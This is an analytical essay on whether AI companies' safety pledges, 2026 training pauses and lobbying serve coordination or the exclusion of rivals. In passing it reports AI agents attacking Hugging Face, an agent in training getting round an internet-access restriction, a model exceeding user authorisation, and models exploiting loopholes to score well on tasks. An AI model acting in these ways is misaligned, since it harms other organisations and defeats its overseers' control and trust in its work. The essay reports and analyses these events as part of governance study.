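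Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, through a connection that appeared to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used. They also measured concentration, which rises when a few large vendors hold more of the market.

| Change since before enforcement | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites' use of all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
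| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Websites' use of advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Websites dropped vendors but tended to keep the biggest, so Google and Facebook lost less than small competitors. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a website may trust a large vendor to offer a better product or to comply more reliably. Concentration increased whether or not sites asked visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites' own choices caused the increase. This could have happened even if neither Google nor Facebook wanted the regulation. French regulators later fined both companies over their use of cookies, the small files that track visitors.

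The first-week figures are the most reliable, because three-quarters of the drop in vendor use came within two days of the enforcement date. The return to earlier levels is harder to interpret. Websites had been adding vendors for years before the GDPR, so some of the recovery may be ordinary growth that hid a lasting effect. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have become less cautious once they saw that. Johnson and colleagues had no data on vendors' prices, so they couldn't tell whether websites paid more.

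The GDPR case suggests that exempting small AI companies from safety rules might not protect their sales. If a hospital could face a large fine for using an unsafe model, it might buy from Microsoft instead of a start-up, even if the start-up were exempt. Publishing an inexpensive safety test would help small firms more than an exemption, because they could use the test to reassure buyers.

### What made the difference

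In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who studied Responsible Care with Michael Lenox, later described three features of effective self-regulation. Pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation keeps members in line, someone impartial checks on them, and they have a forum for changing the rules as the programme grows. In its first decade, Responsible Care had plenty of forums, with thousands of association meetings a year, but it had no impartial checks and only mild pressure. The meetings were apparently not enough to make its members improve faster than other firms.

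King and Lenox also proposed that "informed outsiders" should impose penalties. These people would know enough to recognise bad performance but would not be competitors, who might go easy on one another or use penalties against a rival. INPO only partly met this standard because its reviewers came from the industry. However, the NRC was an outsider, and power companies had little to gain from harming one another. A safety body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would need more independence than INPO had, since any penalty it imposed on a fourth developer could bring its founders more customers.

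The cases about rules show how easy it is to mistake an uneven burden for an attempt to exclude rivals. Small textile firms disappeared faster than large ones, but their industry had fought the standard, and imports could explain much of the decline. Small advertising vendors lost market share under the GDPR because of decisions websites made. Philip Morris is the best example of a leading firm that worked for a rule likely to hurt its rivals, but it may have supported the rule because it wanted certainty or a weak law.

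A strong case for exclusion would therefore need evidence that the leading firm pushed for clauses that burden its rivals and do little for safety, and that the same rule kept holding those rivals back after the initial rush to comply.

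## Do the companies keep their promises when it costs them?

The closest AI equivalent to the study of Responsible Care is a scorecard by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and answered them for 16 companies: the 15 that signed in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024. The two disagreed on about a quarter of the 480 answers, which the whole team then settled.

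The 16 companies scored 53% on average, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. They did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The lower figure is more plausible, because with 11 zeros and no company above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.

A company can score zero without having broken its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no published evidence. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good defences against theft has an obvious reason not to describe them. Secrecy explains the second-lowest score, 34% for rewarding outsiders who report faults, less well, since nobody will claim a reward they haven't heard of.

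Every company published its models' capabilities, which is close to advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they did through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. This pattern favours the reputation explanation, under which companies keep the promises that are easy to keep and easy for customers to see. It hardly supports the coordination explanation, because the White House set up no way to check compliance and rivals couldn't have told from public material which companies were breaking their promises.

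The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. The fixed cost of writing safety reports could produce a gap like this. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the promises were a better fit for the first seven signatories' business practices. If so, those companies scored well without giving up much. But the gap kept no company out of the market. Cohere scored 43% and Stability AI 37%, and both could keep selling as before. Their scores would affect competition only if a legislature made something like the 30 questions compulsory for firms of that size.

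### Frameworks that promise little

The frameworks that companies wrote after the Seoul summit cover the harder question of when to stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores rate the commitments in each framework, not whether the company keeps them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

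The frameworks' low marks are also weak evidence against the idea that companies wrote them to keep rivals out. A company with that aim would have a reason to write a demanding framework, but most of these would be cheap for a small firm to copy. Modest frameworks fit better with companies wanting to make a stricter law look unnecessary.

The newest broad assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), which graded nine companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, seven researchers and governance experts set the grades using public data and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic got a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't answer the survey, so the reviewers would have missed anything those four do but don't disclose.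 Mistral, which came last, said the method didn't suit its approach to developing models. The institute openly wants its grades to put pressure on companies' reputations, so it may grade strictly.

Neither exercise was an audit. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* said that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks were limited, partly because no standard audit exists. Most of the evidence on compliance therefore comes from particular disputes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tracked.

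The clearest case involves xAI, which promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for writing code. In February 2026, OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Under Gallagher's reading of the company's framework, that required safeguards against the model acting on aims of its own. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

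Google's case is less clear. In the same month, it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, but the company first pointed to its evaluations of the older model. It later told the Midas Project that it had run more evaluations. If so, it may have kept its promise without publishing the evidence.

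In all three disputes the company interpreted its own rule in the way that let it release the model, and nobody had the authority to overrule it. A pact between rivals couldn't survive if each company could do that. The disputes fit the explanations in which a company benefits mainly from making a promise rather than keeping it, such as by improving its reputation or heading off a law.

### Permission to follow a rival

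Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to put specified safeguards in place or pause if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. The policy had at least a small effect in February 2025, when safety staff feared that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about to launch, could help someone make biological weapons. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), drawing on Bloomberg, reports that Amodei delayed the launch although he was closing a multibillion-dollar funding round. After nearly a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. A delay this short is a weak test of a promise to pause, but the company did stop and check when it was inconvenient.

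In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the pledge to pause if the company couldn't provide adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Gallagher quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, who told *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

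Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a subtler reason. He said the old rule created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If a bad result will stop the company's main product while its rivals keep selling theirs, the testers know which result their colleagues want. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. His argument is a good reason not to let a company evaluate itself, but it doesn't require giving up the pause, because an outside tester would relieve the same pressure.

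The other two leading developers had escape clauses earlier. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, judge that the change adds little to the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework is vaguer, and the company's adoption of its measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Even Anthropic's stricter October 2024 policy had a footnote allowing the company to lower its safeguards if a rival moved ahead dangerously, provided it acknowledged the risk and pressed the US government to act.

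Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" because all four had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that, in some cases, a company's actions now depend on its competitors.

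Such a clause doesn't prove that a developer is insincere. In the game with an outsider, A and B both do better by leaving their pact once a strong rival ignores it, so a developer that sincerely wanted coordination would reserve the right to leave. The unconditional pledge is harder to explain, because in the game's terms it committed Anthropic to a payoff of 1 while a rival took 8.

But a promise that lapses whenever any one rival misbehaves gives little assurance when there are many rivals. If each of four rivals has an 80% chance of being careful, and they decide independently, the chance that all four are careful is 41%. Anthropic had earlier offered to slow down if every rival did the same. In *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical essay, Tech Trenches recalls dismissing that offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept".

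The OpenAI and Google DeepMind clauses only permit loosening, and each company judges for itself what its rivals are doing. A clause written for coordination would also commit the company to stronger safeguards once its rivals had adopted them, and would let someone else judge the rivals. To its credit, OpenAI requires its safeguards to stay ahead of the rival's, a condition that a firm looking only for an excuse wouldn't need. On the whole, the clauses reflect the problem that coordination is meant to solve but do nothing to solve it. They don't look much like preparation for excluding competitors either, since a company hoping that legislators would impose its policy on others had little reason to delete the strictest part.

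These changes can be read more charitably. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argued that commitments of this kind are early drafts, which companies should try out and revise as they learn, much as they do with products. He suggested judging companies partly by how often they revise and whether they settle the questions they left open. But a company that was only learning from experience would presumably tighten a rule sometimes, and four companies all loosened their rules on pausing.

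Anthropic also avoided giving its detailed promises legal force. Shortly before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, it published a separate, thinner document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy the law. Gallagher considers this an attempt to minimise commitments. Fear of lawsuits would lead a company to do this, and it gave regulators a less demanding standard to measure other companies against.

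### What the companies gave up in 2026

During 2026 the two companies that made the most of their safety promises also took several steps that could have cost them money.

| Step | What the company did | Evidence for it | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricted Mythos | Kept it from general customers for about four months | Outsiders could see that it wasn't on general sale | Part of a lead of several months, by Amodei's account |
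| OpenAI paused training | Stopped some training for two weeks in August, and more in September | OpenAI's statements | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled a release planned for October | Press reports, and the model's absence from the market | At most seven weeks without a new flagship |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining | Moved the start from November to January | Its own statements, one of them in a share prospectus | At least six weeks on the next model |
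| Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait | Keeps each new frontier model out of research on its successors for two weeks | Its own statement | Probably small |

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is the best evidence that a company would give up sales of a finished product. Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk" of its lead. He had good reason to overstate the loss, and selected organisations had access from April. But OpenAI and Google were selling to everyone in those months, and withholding the model probably did not win Anthropic any customers.

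OpenAI's pauses came straight after security incidents. Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and a two-week pause in training intended for deployment followed in August. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days after restarting, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, so the pause didn't keep its flagship off the market for long. On 20 September an agent in training got round a restriction on its internet access. Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models.

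Any company whose software had broken into another company's systems would have to stop and repair it, whatever its rivals were doing, or face lawsuits and investigations. OpenAI's pauses therefore suggest that it takes such accidents seriously, but they aren't evidence of a pact. OpenAI didn't make them conditional on anyone else's restraint.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra has a similar explanation. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised. Customers have an immediate reason to complain when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to be cautious. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* notes that OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November.

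One outside test suggests that the successor cheats on tasks less often than its competitors. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the start-up Gray Swan measured how often models exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it controls its own findings, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Cheating on a task also isn't quite the fault that reportedly stopped GPT-6.1.

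On 30 November, Amodei announced the delay to pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. He said that no incident had prompted it and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile blog post, notes that Anthropic is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at spotting misuse.

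Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had also already disclosed a delay of more than a month, to protect its weights from theft, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The disclosure makes the delay more credible because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus is a legal risk. It also makes the motive more ordinary, since a company about to train its most valuable asset would want better security whether or not it worried about the public.

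The 15.9% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day of Amodei's essay doesn't show that investors saw the delay as a benefit. Investors had known about the delay for a month, the essay also proposed legislation, and the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy.

Saving money doesn't explain the delay well either, because Anthropic stopped alone and would probably lose more revenue from departing customers than it saved on training.

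Six weeks is a fairly long time at Anthropic's current speed. METR studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. If all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would lose about as much progress as it used to make in three months. But progress won't stop. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and the delay doesn't prevent Anthropic from improving or using them.

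Critics have pointed out that Anthropic was accelerating while its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. The acceleration shows that his call in September had not yet slowed his own company, but it doesn't show that he was insincere, because in the two-developer game a firm that wants a pact goes fast until it gets one.

The 14-day wait sets Anthropic's research back by less than 14 days, because its researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new one's advantage over it. If each new model made research 10% faster than the last, they would lose about a day and a half of work. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what counts as such. The wait may still be useful as an experiment, because it gives people time to study a model before Anthropic uses it to help build another.

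Anthropic may already face a harder test of its policy, which includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who wrote that it looked to her as if the company had crossed that threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised on 5 November to report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy. Karnofsky expected a company in this situation to face pressure to find that it had not crossed the threshold.

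### Outsiders with passes

On 12 September, Amodei pledged to admit embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the pledge. Amodei's pledge comes closest to the outside checking that a pact would need.

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting company it already does business with, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. It has also admitted six METR researchers on much more generous terms, described in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are noticeably tighter than METR's at Anthropic.

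| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six researchers | Six researchers for four months |
| Access | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers |
| What the company can ask to remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture | Confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
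| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo can publish what it learns this way only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Can the evaluator explain the gaps? | Yes | Yes |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord of 29 September and didn't mention Altman's pledge. In his review of Amodei's second pacing essay, Mowshowitz adds that neither company is giving evaluators the same access as an employee, because both have intellectual property to hide.

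OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Outsiders can't tell who is right. But if the remaining staff are afraid to talk, as Balesni says they are, an evaluator with access to the building will learn less than the contract suggests.

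The direct cost of evaluators is small. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years alongside Accenture. That is $200 million a year, about 0.3% of revenue at Anthropic's August rate. Losing control over bad news is a bigger sacrifice. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR published its finding that the company was speeding up. That study was separate from the evaluator pledge, but it relied on the same kind of access, and Anthropic let METR publish the conclusion.

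Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence, and METR says the cuts included the majority of what it had found most useful. McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and they point to a lasting problem for any pact, because facts that would prove to a rival how fast a company is moving would often also help the rival catch up.

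The pledges are the best sign of coordination in the record so far, since one company followed another and both let in outsiders who can report on unreleased models, but they could have other causes. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies expanded their work with evaluators after the summer's incidents, and the government was also asking for outside assessment. If OpenAI had been responding mainly to Anthropic, its terms would probably look more like Anthropic's. Neither company has committed to any particular response if an evaluator reports that the other is being reckless.

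### One company's restraint

The Indian Express lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) among the supporters of Amodei's September call. Their support didn't lead to a common slowdown. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 that month. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

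Therefore, neither Anthropic's delay to pretraining nor OpenAI's pauses in 2026 depended on what the other company did. The two-developer game predicts neither, so the companies must have considered something it leaves out, such as the damage another accident would do, or judged that losing a few weeks wouldn't hurt them much.

Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has since published figures on how well its successive base models predict text, and suggested that such a measure could help to pace frontier development. Companies would need a common measure of progress to agree on a joint slowdown. But in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know one another's capabilities take greater risks, so publishing the figures without an agreement might lead companies to do the same.

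The record makes it hard to dismiss the promises as just talk. Companies that cared only about appearances would have sold Mythos to everyone in the spring and released GPT-6.1 on time, with a longer safety report. Albergotti (2025) had already concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

The charge of exclusion is different, because a company may accept a real cost to shut out rivals. In the invented market of three firms, a rule that drove one firm out raised each survivor's profits by $100 million a year. Suppose a developer could raise the chance of such a rule by ten percentage points by delaying a model, at a cost of $50 million. The delay would be worth $10 million a year on average and would pay for itself in five years. Whatever their motives, the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI both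 cited their own recent pauses when calling for tighter rules on 30 November, according to Grande (2026).

A firm that mainly feared newcomers would be reluctant to give them six weeks to catch up, but this is only weak evidence against the accusation. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, responded to Amodei's November essay by arguing that the leading laboratories would write the rules and then shut others out. A longer delay at Anthropic wouldn't answer his complaint, which is about who gets to write the law.

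## What have the companies asked lawmakers for?

The leading developers have been asking for laws since 2023, but rarely for the same ones. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should create an agency to license AI systems above a certain level of capability. The agency would set safety standards and could revoke the licence of a developer that broke them. He added that a new law shouldn't slow small companies, open-source projects or researchers. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside him, saw less need for a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses of AI.

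Amodei also testified that year and, according to The American Conservative, asked for a "testing and auditing regime". *Lab Statements on AI Governance*, by Wei, Moulange and colleagues, compares the public statements OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were making at the time. All three supported independent evaluation of models before release. OpenAI also supported licensing, while Anthropic wanted developers to register and to notify the government before large training runs. The researchers found no similar statement from Google, but they spent only nine hours on the search and may have missed one.

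A company that wants to keep newcomers out should prefer licensing to a registry, because a licensing agency can reject applicants while a registry only records them. OpenAI, which had the best-known product, favored licensing in 2023. This is probably the best early evidence for the barrier explanation, although Sam Altman's wish to spare small firms weakens it.

In Brussels, by contrast, OpenAI had argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, even if customers could put it to high-risk uses. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company made this argument in a paper it sent to European officials in September 2022. OpenAI also objected to an amendment that would have classed some systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for a human's. Microsoft and Google had argued, according to *Time*, that the duties should fall on the companies applying AI to a risky purpose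 rather than on the developers. The draft that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 gave the makers of models like GPT-3 lighter duties.

OpenAI could consistently want licences for very powerful future systems and light rules for GPT-3. But the licence was an idea that had not been put into a bill, while the European rules that OpenAI tried to weaken were about to apply to products it was selling, and could have cost it money. The position that *Time* attributes to Microsoft and Google could also have burdened small firms, since many of the companies that build a hiring tool or a medical assistant on someone else's model are start-ups. In that case, a large developer gains by moving the duty to its customers, even without a strict law.

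### How the companies divided over California

In 2024, the companies disagreed about California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models test them for catastrophic risks and accept liability for disasters caused by their carelessness. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. In July, Anthropic asked for amendments, including the removal of a planned state agency and of penalties for companies whose models had not yet caused harm. After legislators accepted many of its requests, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, called it a tough decision and said that California should probably pass the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

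A year later, Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the law on published safety frameworks. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI and Meta lobbied against the bill. Meta called it a positive step after it became law.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal limits on state laws (2025) | Later or overall change |
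|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Asked for relief from state laws | Called for mandatory national rules in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then gave cautious support | Supported | Opposed a ten-year freeze | Moved from transparency rules to a power to block models |
| Google | Opposed | A trade group it funds opposed it | Asked for federal preemption | Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body in 2026 |
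| Meta | Opposed | Lobbied against it | Lobbied for the freeze, according to the *Financial Times* | Spoke well of SB 53 after it passed |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No prominent position | No prominent position | Sued over Colorado's AI law in April 2026 |

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic, founded in 2021, and the owner of xAI, founded in 2023, supported it. If strict safety law protects incumbents, the largest companies should have supported the bill and the younger ones should have opposed it. The three opponents evidently didn't expect it to hurt their rivals more than it hurt them.

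Some start-up investors did oppose SB 1047, as the barrier explanation predicts. Y Combinator organised a letter against it that many founders signed, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. Anthropic was a young company, but it already had billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. Musk had publicly voiced worries about AI for a decade, but he was also suing OpenAI, and a law that raised OpenAI's costs would have suited him as a challenger.

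The amendments are better evidence of Anthropic's aims than its final letter. Dropping the agency and the early penalties reduced the state's power over every developer the bill covered, including Anthropic, and shifted none of the burden onto smaller firms. Anthropic seems to have been trying to limit its own legal exposure, and perhaps to get a bill that could pass.

OpenAI's request about SB 53 fits the barrier explanation better. The company already had a testing agreement with the federal government and had signed the EU's Code, and it asked California to count these toward the state's requirements. A newcomer without those agreements would have had to meet the state's own requirements. However, the law covers only large developers, and a firm that size could also have signed the Code.

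### One federal rule, or none

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for protection from state AI laws. It counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year and proposed exempting companies that voluntarily shared their models and knowledge with the federal government. Google also asked that month for federal law to override state AI laws. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous", though two years earlier he had proposed an agency that could withhold a licence.

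Congress then considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years, with no federal law in exchange. Amodei publicly opposed this. According to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*, he argued that AI was advancing too fast for a ten-year freeze and that the country could end up with nobody in charge. He asked for a national standard requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the freeze.

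His critics thought he was underestimating how far the states wanted to go. Reason quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who said that the leading state proposals went well beyond transparency and included audits, liability and criminal penalties. Chilson saw the choice as one between a light national rule and intrusive state ones.

Conflicting state laws cause some trouble. *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*, a blog post by the pseudonymous lockestep1776 in favour of a national standard, gives an example. California gives large developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, while New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives them seventy-two hours. A company covered by both has to meet the shorter deadline, so New York has in effect set the rule for companies based in California. Even so, members of both parties have opposed federal preemption. According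 to the post, 203 state legislators from 42 states, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter against the leading federal draft in June 2026.

Federal law has often followed this sort of pressure. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) studied how Congress treated earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food. They found that Congress usually doesn't displace state laws without replacing them with a federal rule. It is most likely to act when supporters of regulation can make a deal with an industry that fears a growing number of state requirements more than a single federal one.

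A company may therefore ask for national regulation because it wants fewer rules in total, without considering newcomers. OpenAI's 2025 proposal to Washington, for example, would have replaced binding state laws with voluntary cooperation. If those state laws were already keeping out OpenAI's competitors, removing them would have exposed the company to more competition.

AI companies, investors and executives have also spent heavily on elections. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and favours a national framework over separate state laws. Meta set up political committees to support candidates friendly to AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Brockman's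 contribution was personal, so it doesn't prove OpenAI's policy. Still, incumbents would be unlikely to fund opposite sides of the same elections if they had agreed to use safety law to keep others out.

### From disclosure to the power to stop a model

Amodei asked for much more in June 2026. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that regulators test frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration tests planes. The government could block a model, or have it withdrawn, if outside testing found an unacceptable risk in one of four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes the other three worse. He also wanted legal limits on this power so that officials couldn't use it to reward friends or punish enemies. Axios reported the essay on 10 June in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), two days before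 the export-control order against Anthropic. That order may have made his request for legal limits more urgent.

Anthropic published a detailed framework at the same time. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, fines rise with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue, so they would be larger for Anthropic than for a smaller competitor. The framework covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and only if the developer's revenue or research spending also exceeds a threshold. According to The Decoder, developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a system would rate and assign evaluators so that companies couldn't choose a lenient one.

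Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body modelled on FINRA, which supervises stockbrokers. FINRA is funded by the firms it supervises, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves most of its rules. A similar body for AI could hire people who understand frontier models faster than a new government department could, but AI companies would be funding their own supervisor. David Sacks objected that companies would end up waiting in line for its approval, much as he had said of Amodei's plans. Whether he is right depends on what the body would approve. FINRA admits firms to the business and inspects them but doesn't approve each trade. An AI body that licensed developers would delay each newcomer once, while one that approved models would delay every release.

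Reuters reported on September 9 that OpenAI was pushing for mandatory national safety rules. The company also reversed its position that month on California bills including SB 813 and AB 1405, both about independent checks on AI. On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for compatible national and international standards, with common measurements and common ways of reporting incidents.

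In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published between those two statements, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI development had been speeding up since about the summer, because AI was helping to build its own successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly aligned swarm could do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed embedded evaluators, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally agreements with governments such as China's. He wanted governments to require evaluators at every frontier company, and said some kinds of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

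The second essay, on 30 November, turned this into an outline for legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, lists five principles:

| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make developers assess a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release |
| Testing and auditing | Have agencies or licensed outsiders test models, with a government power to block release, internal use or training |
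| Embedded evaluators | Put outsiders with employee-like access inside each frontier developer |
| A speed limit on self-improvement | Make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a more capable new model helps to build its successors |
| Pacing | Stop models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security |

The June proposal dealt mainly with releasing models, while the November one would let the government stop a company from training a model. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on technology and investment, calls the combination of testing and pacing close to "a license to train". He also points out that in September Amodei had considered two ways of pacing, limiting the computing power used for capabilities research and setting capability thresholds. Parekh says Amodei now prefers the thresholds because they reward companies for making models safer.

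This is the sort of power Altman asked for in 2023, and the old objection to it applies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam complains that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Amodei does ask for a defined administrative process, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, includes that condition in its summary of the plan. Such a process makes arbitrary decisions easier to challenge in court, though a start-up would have less money than Anthropic to do so.

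The waiting period fits the barrier explanation poorly. It would apply to models that advance the frontier, so a developer some way behind could keep using its newest model for research while the leaders waited. Amodei says the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of two or three months could therefore let a close rival catch up, unless that rival also had to wait. If every leading developer has to wait each time, their order may stay much the same. That would protect whoever is ahead when the law passes from the other leaders, but it would do little to stop a newcomer.

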